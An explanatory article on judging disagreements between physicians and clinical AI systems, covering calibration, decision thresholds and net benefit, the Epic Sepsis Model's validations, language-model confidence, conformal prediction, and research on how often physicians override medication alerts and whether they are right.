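A physician and an AI system can estimate the same risk for a patient and still differ on whether to treat. Suppose both put a woman's risk of sepsis at 15%. The system recommends antibiotics because the hospital set it to act above 10%, while the physician holds off because she treats only above 20%. The patient's later course can't show which recommendation was right, because both were based on the same risk estimate. The hospital and the physician disagree about how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable to avoid missing one case.

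In other cases, the AI and the physician disagree about the risk itself. To judge a disagreement, we need to know whether the stated risk is accurate and how high the risk must be for treatment to do more good than harm.

### Comparing stated risks with outcomes

To check calibration, researchers sort patients by the risk the system gave them, often into ten groups of equal size, as *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* does for hospital readmissions. They then compare the average stated risk in each group with the share of patients who turned out to have the condition. The example here uses three groups, which are enough to show the method. A system has estimated the risk of infection for 1,000 invented patients.

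| Stated risk | Patients | Infections expected | Infections found | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 | 90 | 15% |
| 40% | 300 | 120 | 114 | 38% |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 56 | 56% |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 260 | 26% |

The system predicted 260 infections and 260 occurred, so its risks are right on average. But they are too extreme, because infections were more common than predicted among patients given a 10% risk and far less common than predicted among those given an 80% risk.

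A calibration curve plots the stated risk along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. If the system is well calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal. In this example, it starts above the diagonal and ends below it.

Statisticians summarise the curve with two numbers, the intercept *a* and the slope *b*, which they get by fitting

ln(observed odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(stated odds).

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a risk of 20% is odds of 0.25. The slope shows whether the stated risks are spread out by the right amount. Its ideal value is 1, and a slope below 1 means high risks are too high and low risks too low. For example, with a slope of 0.63 and no error at 50%, the actual risk is 80% when the stated risk is 90%, and 20% when the stated risk is 10%. Statisticians usually estimate the intercept with the slope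 held at 1, so that it measures only whether risks are too high or too low overall. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative intercept means the system overstates risk. In the table, the intercept is 0 and the slope is about 0.6.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a real model whose calibration slope and intercept were both poor. Researchers developed the model for narrowed heart arteries with 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, and others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria. The slope was 0.63. The intercept was −1.04, which means that the true odds were on average about a third of the stated odds. This overestimation is surprising because the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients) than among the patients used to develop the model (31%), a difference that alone would be expected to make the stated risks too low.

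Even when the intercept and slope are ideal, the calibration curve can depart from the diagonal in the middle. Estimating the curve precisely takes many patients. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 with the condition and 200 without it, which means several thousand patients in all for a condition as rare as sepsis. They also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which many studies report as proof of calibration, because it doesn't show the size or direction of the errors.

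### Perfect ranking, wrong risks

Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores, so a system can have perfect discrimination and still state the wrong risks. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have an infection, and the system gives those 10 a risk of 40% and the other 90 a risk of 30%. Its discrimination is perfect because every infected patient scores higher than every uninfected one. But its stated risks add up to 31 expected infections, about three times the real number, and a hospital that treated everyone above 20% would treat all 100 patients.

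A system that gave all 100 patients a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated if 10 of them had the outcome, but it would be useless because it wouldn't distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

Van Calster and colleagues describe how miscalibration can affect treatment decisions. Researchers tested two models that estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, with a discrimination of 77.6% against 77.1%, but it overstated their risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham 206. A physician who declined to treat many of those extra men would have disagreed with the model that ranked patients better, and would often have been right.

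Some systems give scores that look like probabilities but aren't. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) points out, for example, that a score of 60 from the Epic Sepsis Model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A physician who sees a score of 60 and thinks the risk is nearer 20% may not be disagreeing with the model.

### Where to act

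Accurate risks still leave open when to act on them. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the condition, *B* the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and *H* the harm of treating one who does not. Treatment then brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. It is worth giving when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

The two sides are equal at the decision threshold *t*, where *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = *H* ÷ *B*. Solving for *t* gives

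*t* = *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*).

If treating one septic patient does nine times as much good as one needless treatment does harm, the threshold for treating is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or a 10% probability of sepsis. If it does four times as much good, the threshold is 20%. Anyone who chooses a threshold therefore also puts a relative value on the two kinds of error, whether or not they mean to.

The threshold also depends on the action. A nurse's visit to the bedside takes a few minutes, so it may be worth making at a risk of 2%, while antibiotics or surgery are justified only at a higher risk. Patients may weigh the same harms differently. For example, some fear a bleed more than a stroke.

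Net benefit uses the threshold to score a whole set of decisions:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ *N*) − (false positives ÷ *N*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*),

where *N* is the number of patients. The last fraction equals *H* ÷ *B*, so the formula converts needless treatments into the same unit as needed ones and subtracts them. Treating nobody scores 0.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis. The system flags 200 of the 1,000, 60 of them correctly. Physicians judging the same patients without the system flag 120, 50 of them correctly.

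| | Needed treatments | Needless treatments | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 60 | 140 | 0.044 | 0.025 |
| Physicians | 50 | 70 | 0.042 | 0.033 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 | −0.125 |

At a threshold of 10%, the system's score is 0.060 − 0.140 ÷ 9, or 0.044, which is equivalent to treating 44 septic patients per 1,000 and nobody else. This is slightly higher than the physicians' score of 0.042. At a threshold of 20%, each needless treatment offsets a quarter of the benefit of a needed one, instead of a ninth, and the physicians score higher, at 0.033 compared with 0.025 for the system.

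The system finds 10 more septic patients than the physicians but treats 70 more people needlessly, or seven for each extra case. This is worthwhile only if missing one case of sepsis is worse than seven needless treatments. The system and the physicians do equally well if treatment is justified once the probability of sepsis reaches 1 in 8, or 12.5%. The system makes better decisions if that threshold is lower, and the physicians do if it is higher, even though nobody disputes which patients were septic.

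The comparison at 20% is a little unfair to the system, because its 200 flags may come from a setting meant for a lower threshold. A hospital that preferred a 20% threshold could raise the system's alert score, which would remove some false positives and a few true positives. Researchers often draw a decision curve for this reason, recalculating the system's flags and net benefit at each threshold. They can't do this for physicians using ordinary records, which show whether a physician treated a patient but rarely what risk the physician estimated. If physicians wrote down their estimates, researchers could tell whether a disagreement with the system was about the risk or the threshold.

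The formula also implies that acting on a set of alerts is better than doing nothing only if their positive predictive value is higher than the decision threshold. If 13% of alerts are correct, treating every flagged patient makes sense only to someone who would treat at a risk below 13%.

### The Epic Sepsis Model, then and now

The best-known dispute over an AI system's risk estimates concerns the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%). Its discrimination was poor (63%), and so was its calibration.

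Clinicians had also recognised most of the cases the model caught. Only 183 of the septic patients it identified had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Epic had reported a discrimination of around 80%. A co-author of the study said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Discrimination figures are also easy to misread. A summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, called the model "63% effective at detecting sepsis early". The 63% was the model's discrimination, and its alerts detected 33% of cases.

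Even that figure may have overstated the model's performance. Clinicians often suspect sepsis and order tests or antibiotics before a patient meets the formal definition, and those orders enter the record the model uses. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore scored version 1 on 77,582 stays at the same hospital from 2018 to 2020, using three cut-off times.

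| Scores counted | Discrimination | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 87% | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 62% | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians first ordered tests or treatment for it | 47% | 20% | 5% |

A coin toss has a discrimination of 50%. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so by the strictest measure an alert hardly changed the chance that a patient had it. Part of the drop may be due to the shortage of data early in a stay, which would handicap any model. But Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that some of the data the model relied on probably reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. If so, agreement between the model and a physician was partly a result of what the physician already thought. A spokesperson for Epic replied that other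 organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and reported a positive impact.

These results describe an old model, version 1, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025, according to Epic.

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, version 2 had a discrimination of 82–92%, against 65–84% for version 1. Version 2's range fell only slightly, to 80–90%, when the analysis counted only scores from before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis.

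Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, from March to August 2024. They had trained it on about 250,000 of the system's past encounters and hid its scores from clinicians, so the scores could not affect treatment. Discrimination was 89% for the definition of sepsis the model was trained on. Like Wong and colleagues, they report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis. But their results are more mixed than that, because discrimination fell to 75% when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, although another measure of accuracy rose.

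Dutta and colleagues call the model's calibration relatively poor. They divided its scores by 100 to treat them as probabilities and found an average gap of about 5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk, which is large when only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. Their decision curves showed a net benefit only at low thresholds. At a score threshold of 9, which they identified as the best balance, the model flagged 21% of all encounters and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. Of the flagged patients, 11.4% had sepsis.

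By the test above, treating everyone flagged at that score would help only if antibiotics were worth giving at a risk below 11.4%. Sending a nurse to check each of them is easier to justify. A physician who examines a flagged patient, finds no sign of infection and withholds antibiotics has used the alert sensibly, and not every such case should count as a disagreement about sepsis.

The figures also depend on what counts as one prediction. Most studies take each patient's highest score, but clinicians receive alerts throughout a stay. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston in 2024. Discrimination was 86% with one score per stay and 62% when they judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed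 within eight hours. The first method gave 6 false alerts for each true one, and the second gave 24. Many hospitals spare their staff by silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, so an early false alarm can silence the system just before sepsis develops. Silencing alerts this way reduced discrimination to 53%.

### Why calibration does not travel

A system's risk estimates can be accurate where its developers tested it and wrong at another hospital. The simplest reason is that the condition may be rarer there. University hospitals may see more patients with a given disease than regional ones, and the model's inputs usually explain only part of the difference. If a laboratory's blood test reads slightly high, that will also raise every risk estimate that depends on the test.

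Other errors come from how developers built the model. A model that is too complex for the amount of data learns chance patterns among the original patients. Its predicted risks for new patients are then too extreme, which gives a calibration slope below 1.

Moving a model to a different hospital can also make it worse at ranking patients by risk. Version 1 of the Epic model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

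A model's calibration can also worsen over time, even if it is used in the same place. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of fertility treatment. Over about ten years, European clinics transferred fewer embryos at a time and froze more of them for later, so an unchanged model that had once given couples accurate estimates of their chance of a birth could become misleading.

Calibration also depends on how the condition is defined. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 2.9% of encounters met one standard definition of sepsis, 2.0% another and 1.2% a third, so no single set of probabilities could be well calibrated for all three. A hospital should check that the system and its physicians are using the same definition of the disease before blaming either for misjudging a risk.

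A system's risk estimates can be accurate overall but wrong for subgroups, because the errors can cancel out. Suppose a system gives 1,000 patients a risk of 20%, and 200 of them turn out to be ill. If 150 of the 500 older patients were ill but only 50 of the 500 younger ones, the true risks were 30% and 10%. If the threshold for treatment is 15%, the system would recommend treating all 1,000, and a physician who treated only the older patients would be right to disagree.

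Tuttle and colleagues' figures may show a similar problem with age, in the opposite direction. Among patients with a score of 25 or more, 22.9% of those under 34 had sepsis, compared with 13.7% of those over 69, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group overall. This suggests that an alert is less likely to indicate sepsis in an older patient, but it is not a full test of calibration because scores above 25 may have differed between the two groups. The model also flagged about a third of the older patients who never developed sepsis.

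Checking calibration in every subgroup is impossible because patients differ in too many ways. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every combination of characteristics "utopic". Hospitals can still check groups that are large enough to test and likely to differ, such as age groups and wards.

### Recalibration

If a model's predicted risks are too high or too low overall, a hospital can often correct them without rebuilding the model. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* did this for a model that sorts sick children by urgency at two Kenyan hospitals, recalculating only its intercept.

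Suppose a system's stated risks average 20% at a new hospital where only 10% of patients have the condition. Those percentages correspond to odds of 0.25 and 0.111, so the hospital multiplies every patient's odds by 0.111 ÷ 0.25, or 0.444. A stated risk of 20% becomes 10%, and 50% becomes 31%. This correction is approximate but usually close. With a treatment threshold of 20%, the system would now recommend treatment only for patients whose original stated risk was above 36%. If a physician declined to treat a patient whose original risk was between 20% and 36%, the system's recommendation would have differed from that decision before the correction but would now match it.

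Changing the intercept doesn't change how patients are ranked, so it can't improve discrimination. If the risks are also too extreme, the hospital has to correct the slope, and if particular inputs have a different meaning locally, it has to re-estimate the whole model, which takes more data. In Innsbruck, re-estimating the model brought the calibration curve much closer to the diagonal. For a score that isn't a probability, like Epic's, a hospital can look up what share of its own past patients with that score had sepsis and show clinicians that number instead.

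All of these corrections rely on knowing who had the condition. If physicians test only some patients, or treat flagged patients before they become ill, the hospital will recalibrate the system to match misleading records.

### How sure language models are

A language model that answers in prose may give no probability. Penda's AI Consult, for instance, showed a colour instead. Researchers have three main ways to get a probability from such a model.

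One way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for it. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) had 12 models answer 1,965 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence from 0% to 100%. The researchers then correlated each model's average confidence in its correct answers with its overall accuracy. This shows whether more confident models are more accurate, but not whether a particular model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

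*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compared the confidence models stated with the probability they internally assigned to their chosen answers, using 2,487 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. All the models tended to be overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was under 10 percentage points for GPT-4o, over 30 for the older GPT-3.5, and over 40 for Phi-3-Mini, a small model. The internal probabilities were generally more accurate than the stated confidence, though only slightly for GPT-4o.

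Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how often it gives the same answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) did this with models including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and found them overconfident despite low accuracy, with smaller models doing worse. Consistency is a poor sign of accuracy if a model makes the same mistake every time.

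Confidence can also depend on how the developer words the request. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (2026), models read descriptions of epileptic seizures and estimated where in the brain the seizures began. Adding worked examples to the instructions raised the models' computed confidence by about 14%, and combining several answers raised it by 35%, but high-confidence answers could still be wrong. When Penda rewrote its instructions to reduce the number of red alerts, it may also have changed how often a red alert was right. Developers should therefore recheck calibration after changing either the instructions or the model.

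These studies are already dated because the models named here all came out in early 2025 or before. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, so newer models may well do better. Exam questions are also a limited guide to the clinic, since each supplies all the facts and has one right answer among a few options. A model that is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence on exams could be badly overconfident about a patient who forgot to mention a drug, for the same reason that a sepsis model can fail at a new hospital.

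### Lists with a known error rate

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible diagnoses instead of one diagnosis with a percentage. It makes the lists long enough to guarantee that they include the right diagnosis in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%, even if the system's own probabilities can't be trusted.

The method needs past cases with known diagnoses that the system did not train on. Suppose a hospital has 99 such cases.

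1. For each case, it subtracts the probability the system gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. If the system gave it 70%, the result is 0.3. A high result means that the truth surprised the system.
2. It puts the 99 results in order and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The general rule is to take the result in position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where *n* is the number of cases.
3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose result would be no higher than the cut-off.

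If the cut-off is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis to which the system assigns a probability of at least 15%. For example, if the system gives a patient with chest pain a 70% probability of angina, 20% of acid reflux and 10% of muscle strain, the list contains angina and reflux. If it gives one diagnosis a probability of 95%, the list contains only that diagnosis.

The guarantee depends on the new patient coming from the same population as the 99. If so, the result for the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the results are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. The system's probabilities don't need to be calibrated for this to hold, but a badly overconfident system will often have given the true diagnosis a tiny probability, so its cut-off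 will be high and its lists long.

The 90% is an average over all patients and can hide large differences between groups. If the lists contain the correct diagnosis for 760 of 800 patients with common diseases and 140 of 200 with rare ones, they are right for 900 of 1,000 patients overall but miss the diagnosis in 30% of those with rare diseases. A hospital can set a separate cut-off for each group if it has enough past cases in each. The guarantee also does not cover each kind of list on its own, so a list with a single diagnosis is not necessarily right 90% of the time. It no longer holds when the patient population changes, so a hospital that adopts another's cut-off has no guarantee until it repeats the procedure with its own cases.

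Such lists could help sort cases where the system and the physician differ. If the physician's diagnosis is on the system's list, the two may not really disagree, and if it isn't, a second look is worthwhile. A system could also withhold its advice when the list is too long to be useful. But the list doesn't reflect how dangerous each disease is. In the chest pain example, a heart attack with a probability of 3% would not appear, although guidelines suggest considering a test at a risk above 2%. A physician who ordered that test would be right to act on a diagnosis the system had left out.

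## How often physicians override, and how often they are right

Most research on overrides concerns medication alerts. When a physician orders a drug, these alerts warn of a possible allergy, a possible interaction with another drug, or a dose that looks wrong. They are simple compared with language models, but researchers have been counting how often physicians override them since about 2000, and in many studies reviewers also judged whether the physician was right.

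### Medication alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from 2000 to early 2019 and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. This is the source of the "46% to 96%" that Singh and colleagues quote. Rates can be much lower for particular kinds of alert. In one study of outpatients, physicians overrode 29% of warnings about duplicate drugs, compared with 85% of suggestions to switch to a preferred drug.

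Other studies give figures inside and outside that range. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital, who overrode 69% of 199 alerts. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), physicians overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. But *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* (2023) reports that physicians in Saudi Arabia overrode only 22% to 29% of alerts, depending on the type of visit.

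The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed also differ widely on how many overrides were appropriate.

| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers considered appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82–98% |
| Switch to a preferred drug | 57–83% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
| Risks for older patients | 14–57% |

These ranges come from the individual studies and don't always match the review's summary, which gives 27% as the lowest figure for kidney alerts.

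Reviewers usually judged that physicians were right to override allergy warnings. Results for kidney and interaction warnings vary too much for an average to be meaningful. Two intensive care studies by largely the same researchers found that 27% of kidney warning overrides were appropriate in 2009–2011 and 87.5% in 2016–2017.

The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on which physicians are studied. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covered eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care providers who overrode interaction alerts most often. Reviewers considered 68% of these 496 overrides appropriate. More than a quarter of the inappropriate ones put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

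Reviewers mostly judged the physician's reason for overriding, not what happened to the patient. For example, they could accept "will monitor as recommended" as a good reason, but Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed the physicians did the monitoring. The reviewers agreed closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), but they were applying criteria they had set together beforehand.

A few studies looked for harm after overrides. In intensive care in 2016–2017, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. This suggests the reviewers were identifying real danger, although what counts as a potential event is partly a matter of opinion. In a study of warnings about high doses, adverse events followed 5 in 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 in 100 appropriate ones. A physician who wrongly overrides a dose warning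 will therefore usually see no harm, which makes the mistake hard to learn from.

### Poor alerts, poor attention or good judgment

A high override rate can mean that the alerts are poor, that physicians aren't paying attention to them, or that physicians have good reasons to disagree.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022), reviewers considered only 28 of 382 alerts (7%) from 2019 and 2020 clinically relevant. The researchers had picked 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the figure doesn't describe alerts in general. But physicians did not override 182 of the 382 alerts, including at least 154 that the reviewers thought irrelevant. A low override rate in that hospital would therefore not have shown that the alerts were useful.

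Hospitals can use their own records to find some poor alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) looks for patients who had already received the drug that set off an allergy warning. If they tolerated it, the warning is probably, but not certainly, false. Poly and colleagues mention a physician who overrode a vancomycin warning because the patient had tolerated the antibiotic before, and the patient then had a severe reaction.

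Physicians who see too many alerts may also stop reading them, which researchers call alert fatigue. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied 4,120 warnings about drugs and kidney function. Prescribers who received more than 20 of these warnings in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. Reviewers considered only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate, and the most frequent overriders did slightly worse than the rest, so specialist knowledge of kidneys is unlikely to be the main reason the first group overrode more.

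Other overrides look more deliberate. One alert warns about anti-inflammatory painkillers when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. According to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 of these alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken these painkillers before and 4% of alerts for other patients, so they weren't dismissing the alert automatically. They may still have been wrong, since someone who tolerated a painkiller for a week could be harmed by taking it for months.

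### Knowledge or error

If a physician reads a sound alert and overrides it, either the physician knows something important that the system doesn't take into account, as with Meehl's broken leg, or the physician is making a mistake.

These explanations predict different outcomes. Suppose a system recommends a blood thinner for 200 patients because 10% of such patients will have a stroke without it, and physicians withhold it from 50 of them. If the physicians are mistaken, about five of those 50 will have strokes. If they know something about those patients that the system didn't take into account, far fewer should have strokes, or the drug should have been unusually dangerous for them.

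*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) tested whether physicians use relevant information that a risk score leaves out. It used records of 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding from the stomach or bowel between 2014 and 2018. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple formula, estimates these patients' risk from nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine facts, then swapped the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge them. If physicians knew nothing beyond the nine facts, a swap would be as likely to improve the decisions as to make them worse. In 1,000 pairs, swapping made the decisions worse in 42 and better in 2. The physicians had evidently noticed something else, perhaps that a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score does not include.

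The physicians had useful information that the score lacked, but the score was still more accurate overall. Physicians admitted 86% of the patients, although only 42% went on to need urgent treatment for bleeding, return to hospital within 30 days or die. Per 1,000 patients, admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have avoided about 50 needless admissions and missed about four more patients who needed care. Whether that is an improvement depends on how high a patient's risk must be to justify admission.

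The test assumes that admission doesn't affect the outcome. That isn't quite true here, because only patients in hospital can have an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding. Decisions to admit may therefore look better informed than they were.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, then tried to work out when a physician's opinion is worth adding to the score. At most scores, physicians' decisions helped to predict which of the patients with that score would do badly. But it was hard to say which patients benefited from a physician's opinion, because 2,893 patients had 669 different combinations of the nine facts. Alur and colleagues therefore sorted the patients into seven groups within which simple algorithms could barely tell them apart. A hospital could then decide for each group whether to rely on the score or ask a physician.

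Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) found much less evidence that physicians had useful private information in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*. They studied 113,000 patients whom about 5,800 physicians in the US Veterans Health Administration treated between 2002 and 2013 for newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Blood thinners prevent about two thirds of these strokes but more than double the risk of major bleeding. Guidelines recommend treatment according to the CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for a previous stroke. Even physicians who had started mentioning the score in their notes departed from the guidelines in more than 40% of cases.

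To find out whether these departures were justified, Abaluck and colleagues used eight randomised trials to estimate how much different patients benefit from the blood thinner warfarin. Warfarin reduced the risk of stroke by about 6 percentage points for patients near the top of the range of benefit and 3 points for those near the bottom. If physicians had good reasons to depart from the guidelines, they should have favoured the patients who would benefit most, but their choices were about as good as picking patients at random.

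*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* reports that physicians would have prevented 14% more strokes for each bleed they caused if they had written the same number of prescriptions but given them to the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores. The paper's headline figure of 22% assumes that physicians strictly follow an improved guideline that also uses the trial estimates. Another version of the paper gives 24%.

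These estimates assume that the trial results apply to veterans, and that physicians weren't responding to differences in benefit that the trials didn't measure. Abaluck and colleagues checked the second assumption by adding data on patients' risk of bleeding and falling, and on how likely they were to take their medicine, and the results hardly changed. Even so, if a patient refused warfarin for fear of a bleed, the analysis might count that as the physician's mistake.

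A lower success rate among overrides doesn't always mean the physicians were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision support boosts PE diagnostic yield on CTPA* describes a study of a tool meant to reduce unnecessary CT scans for blood clots in the lungs of hospital inpatients. Scans found a clot in 18.3% of cases when physicians followed the tool's advice and 14.2% when they overrode it. But physicians who overrode it were scanning patients the tool had rated unlikely to have a clot, so they would find fewer clots even if their judgment was excellent. To find out whether they saw something the tool missed, researchers would need results for similar patients who weren't scanned.

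Mullainathan and Obermeyer faced the same difficulty when they studied heart tests, and they too found that physicians had useful private information and serious blind spots. How often physicians are right to override therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of recommendation.

### When the override rate falls

Singh and colleagues criticise the field for treating overrides as failures to be minimised. A falling override rate is not necessarily good news. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and physicians who reject wrong advice always choose correctly instead. The hospital then changes how it displays the advice, and overrides fall from 150 to 80. The table shows two ways this could happen.

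| | Overrides | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 150 | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| After, if physicians choose better | 80 | 75 | 5 | 30 |
| After, if physicians defer more | 80 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

The override rate falls from 15% to 8% in both cases, but wrong decisions fall by two thirds in one and increase in the other.

Physicians' deference to AI is a realistic worry. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Patel, a hospital physician, describes colleagues who started antibiotics because an alert suggested infection, not because the patient clearly had one. Others hesitated because they were uncomfortable overriding the system. This is one physician's impression, but a hospital monitoring only its override rate would count such cases as successes.

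*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports a "clinician override rate" based on a formula, not on clinicians' decisions. The researchers had the language model Qwen 2.5 diagnose 6,689 heart and circulation cases from a Boston hospital's records from 2001 to 2012. The formula scored each diagnosis, and the researchers counted any score below a threshold as an override. The rate fell from 87.64% to 33.29% when they used a scoring method that included the AI's confidence.

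The score combined the model's stated confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the one in the record, and the length of its answer. The weights and threshold depended on the model's rating of how clear its explanation was. The "override rate" fell as the researchers adjusted these settings, so the drop is not evidence of how physicians would respond to confidence scores.

It doesn't show that the diagnoses improved either. When the model rated its explanation highly, the weights were 0.5 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity and 0.2 for length, and the threshold was 0.55. A diagnosis with a confidence score of 0.8, a similarity of only 0.2 and an ideal length would score

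0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.66,

and the formula would accept it even though it barely resembled the recorded diagnosis. A hospital also couldn't use this formula for a new patient, because there would be no recorded diagnosis to compare with. Yu and colleagues say they plan to compare their results with real physicians' overrides.

### Training systems on overrides

In April 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed using overrides to improve the system's advice. Developers already train language models on people's preferences between two answers. They could use overrides in the same way, because a physician who overrides the system is choosing one treatment over another for a real patient.

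For each recommendation, the system would record the patient's condition, the advice, the clinician's response and identity, the treatment given, how the organisation is paid, and the patient's later outcome. When a clinician disagreed, software would estimate why, because the lesson to draw depends on the reason.

| Reason for the override | Example | What the developer should change |
|---|---|---|
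| Missing information | The patient says she has stopped taking a drug | The data the system receives |
| Clinical disagreement | An experienced physician thinks a potassium level makes the drug unsafe | The system's estimate of which treatment is better |
| Practical obstacle | There is no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing |
| Local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's knowledge of local rules |
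| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | The support that comes with the advice |

The learning step uses a formula for the probability that a clinician prefers treatment *a* to the recommended treatment *r*:

*P*(*a* over *r*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × [*V*(*a*) − *V*(*r*)])).

*V* is the system's estimate of how good a treatment is for this patient, and *β* is larger for clinicians the system rates as more skilled. If *V* is one unit higher for *a* than for *r*, a clinician with a *β* of 2 will choose *a* 88% of the time, and one with a *β* of 0.5 only 62% of the time. Training adjusts *V* to fit the choices clinicians made, giving more weight to those of skilled clinicians. The software then re-estimates each clinician's skill from how well the new values predict their choices, and repeats both steps.

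The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject a good heart failure drug because they have never prescribed it. A system that counted every override equally would learn to stop recommending the drug, although the clinicians only needed help prescribing it.

But the method is circular. The system rates clinicians as skilled if they choose the actions it already rates highly, then learns mostly from them. If the most experienced clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting makes the system learn it faster. A system trained on the warfarin decisions of the veterans' physicians, for example, would have learned from choices that were about as good as chance.

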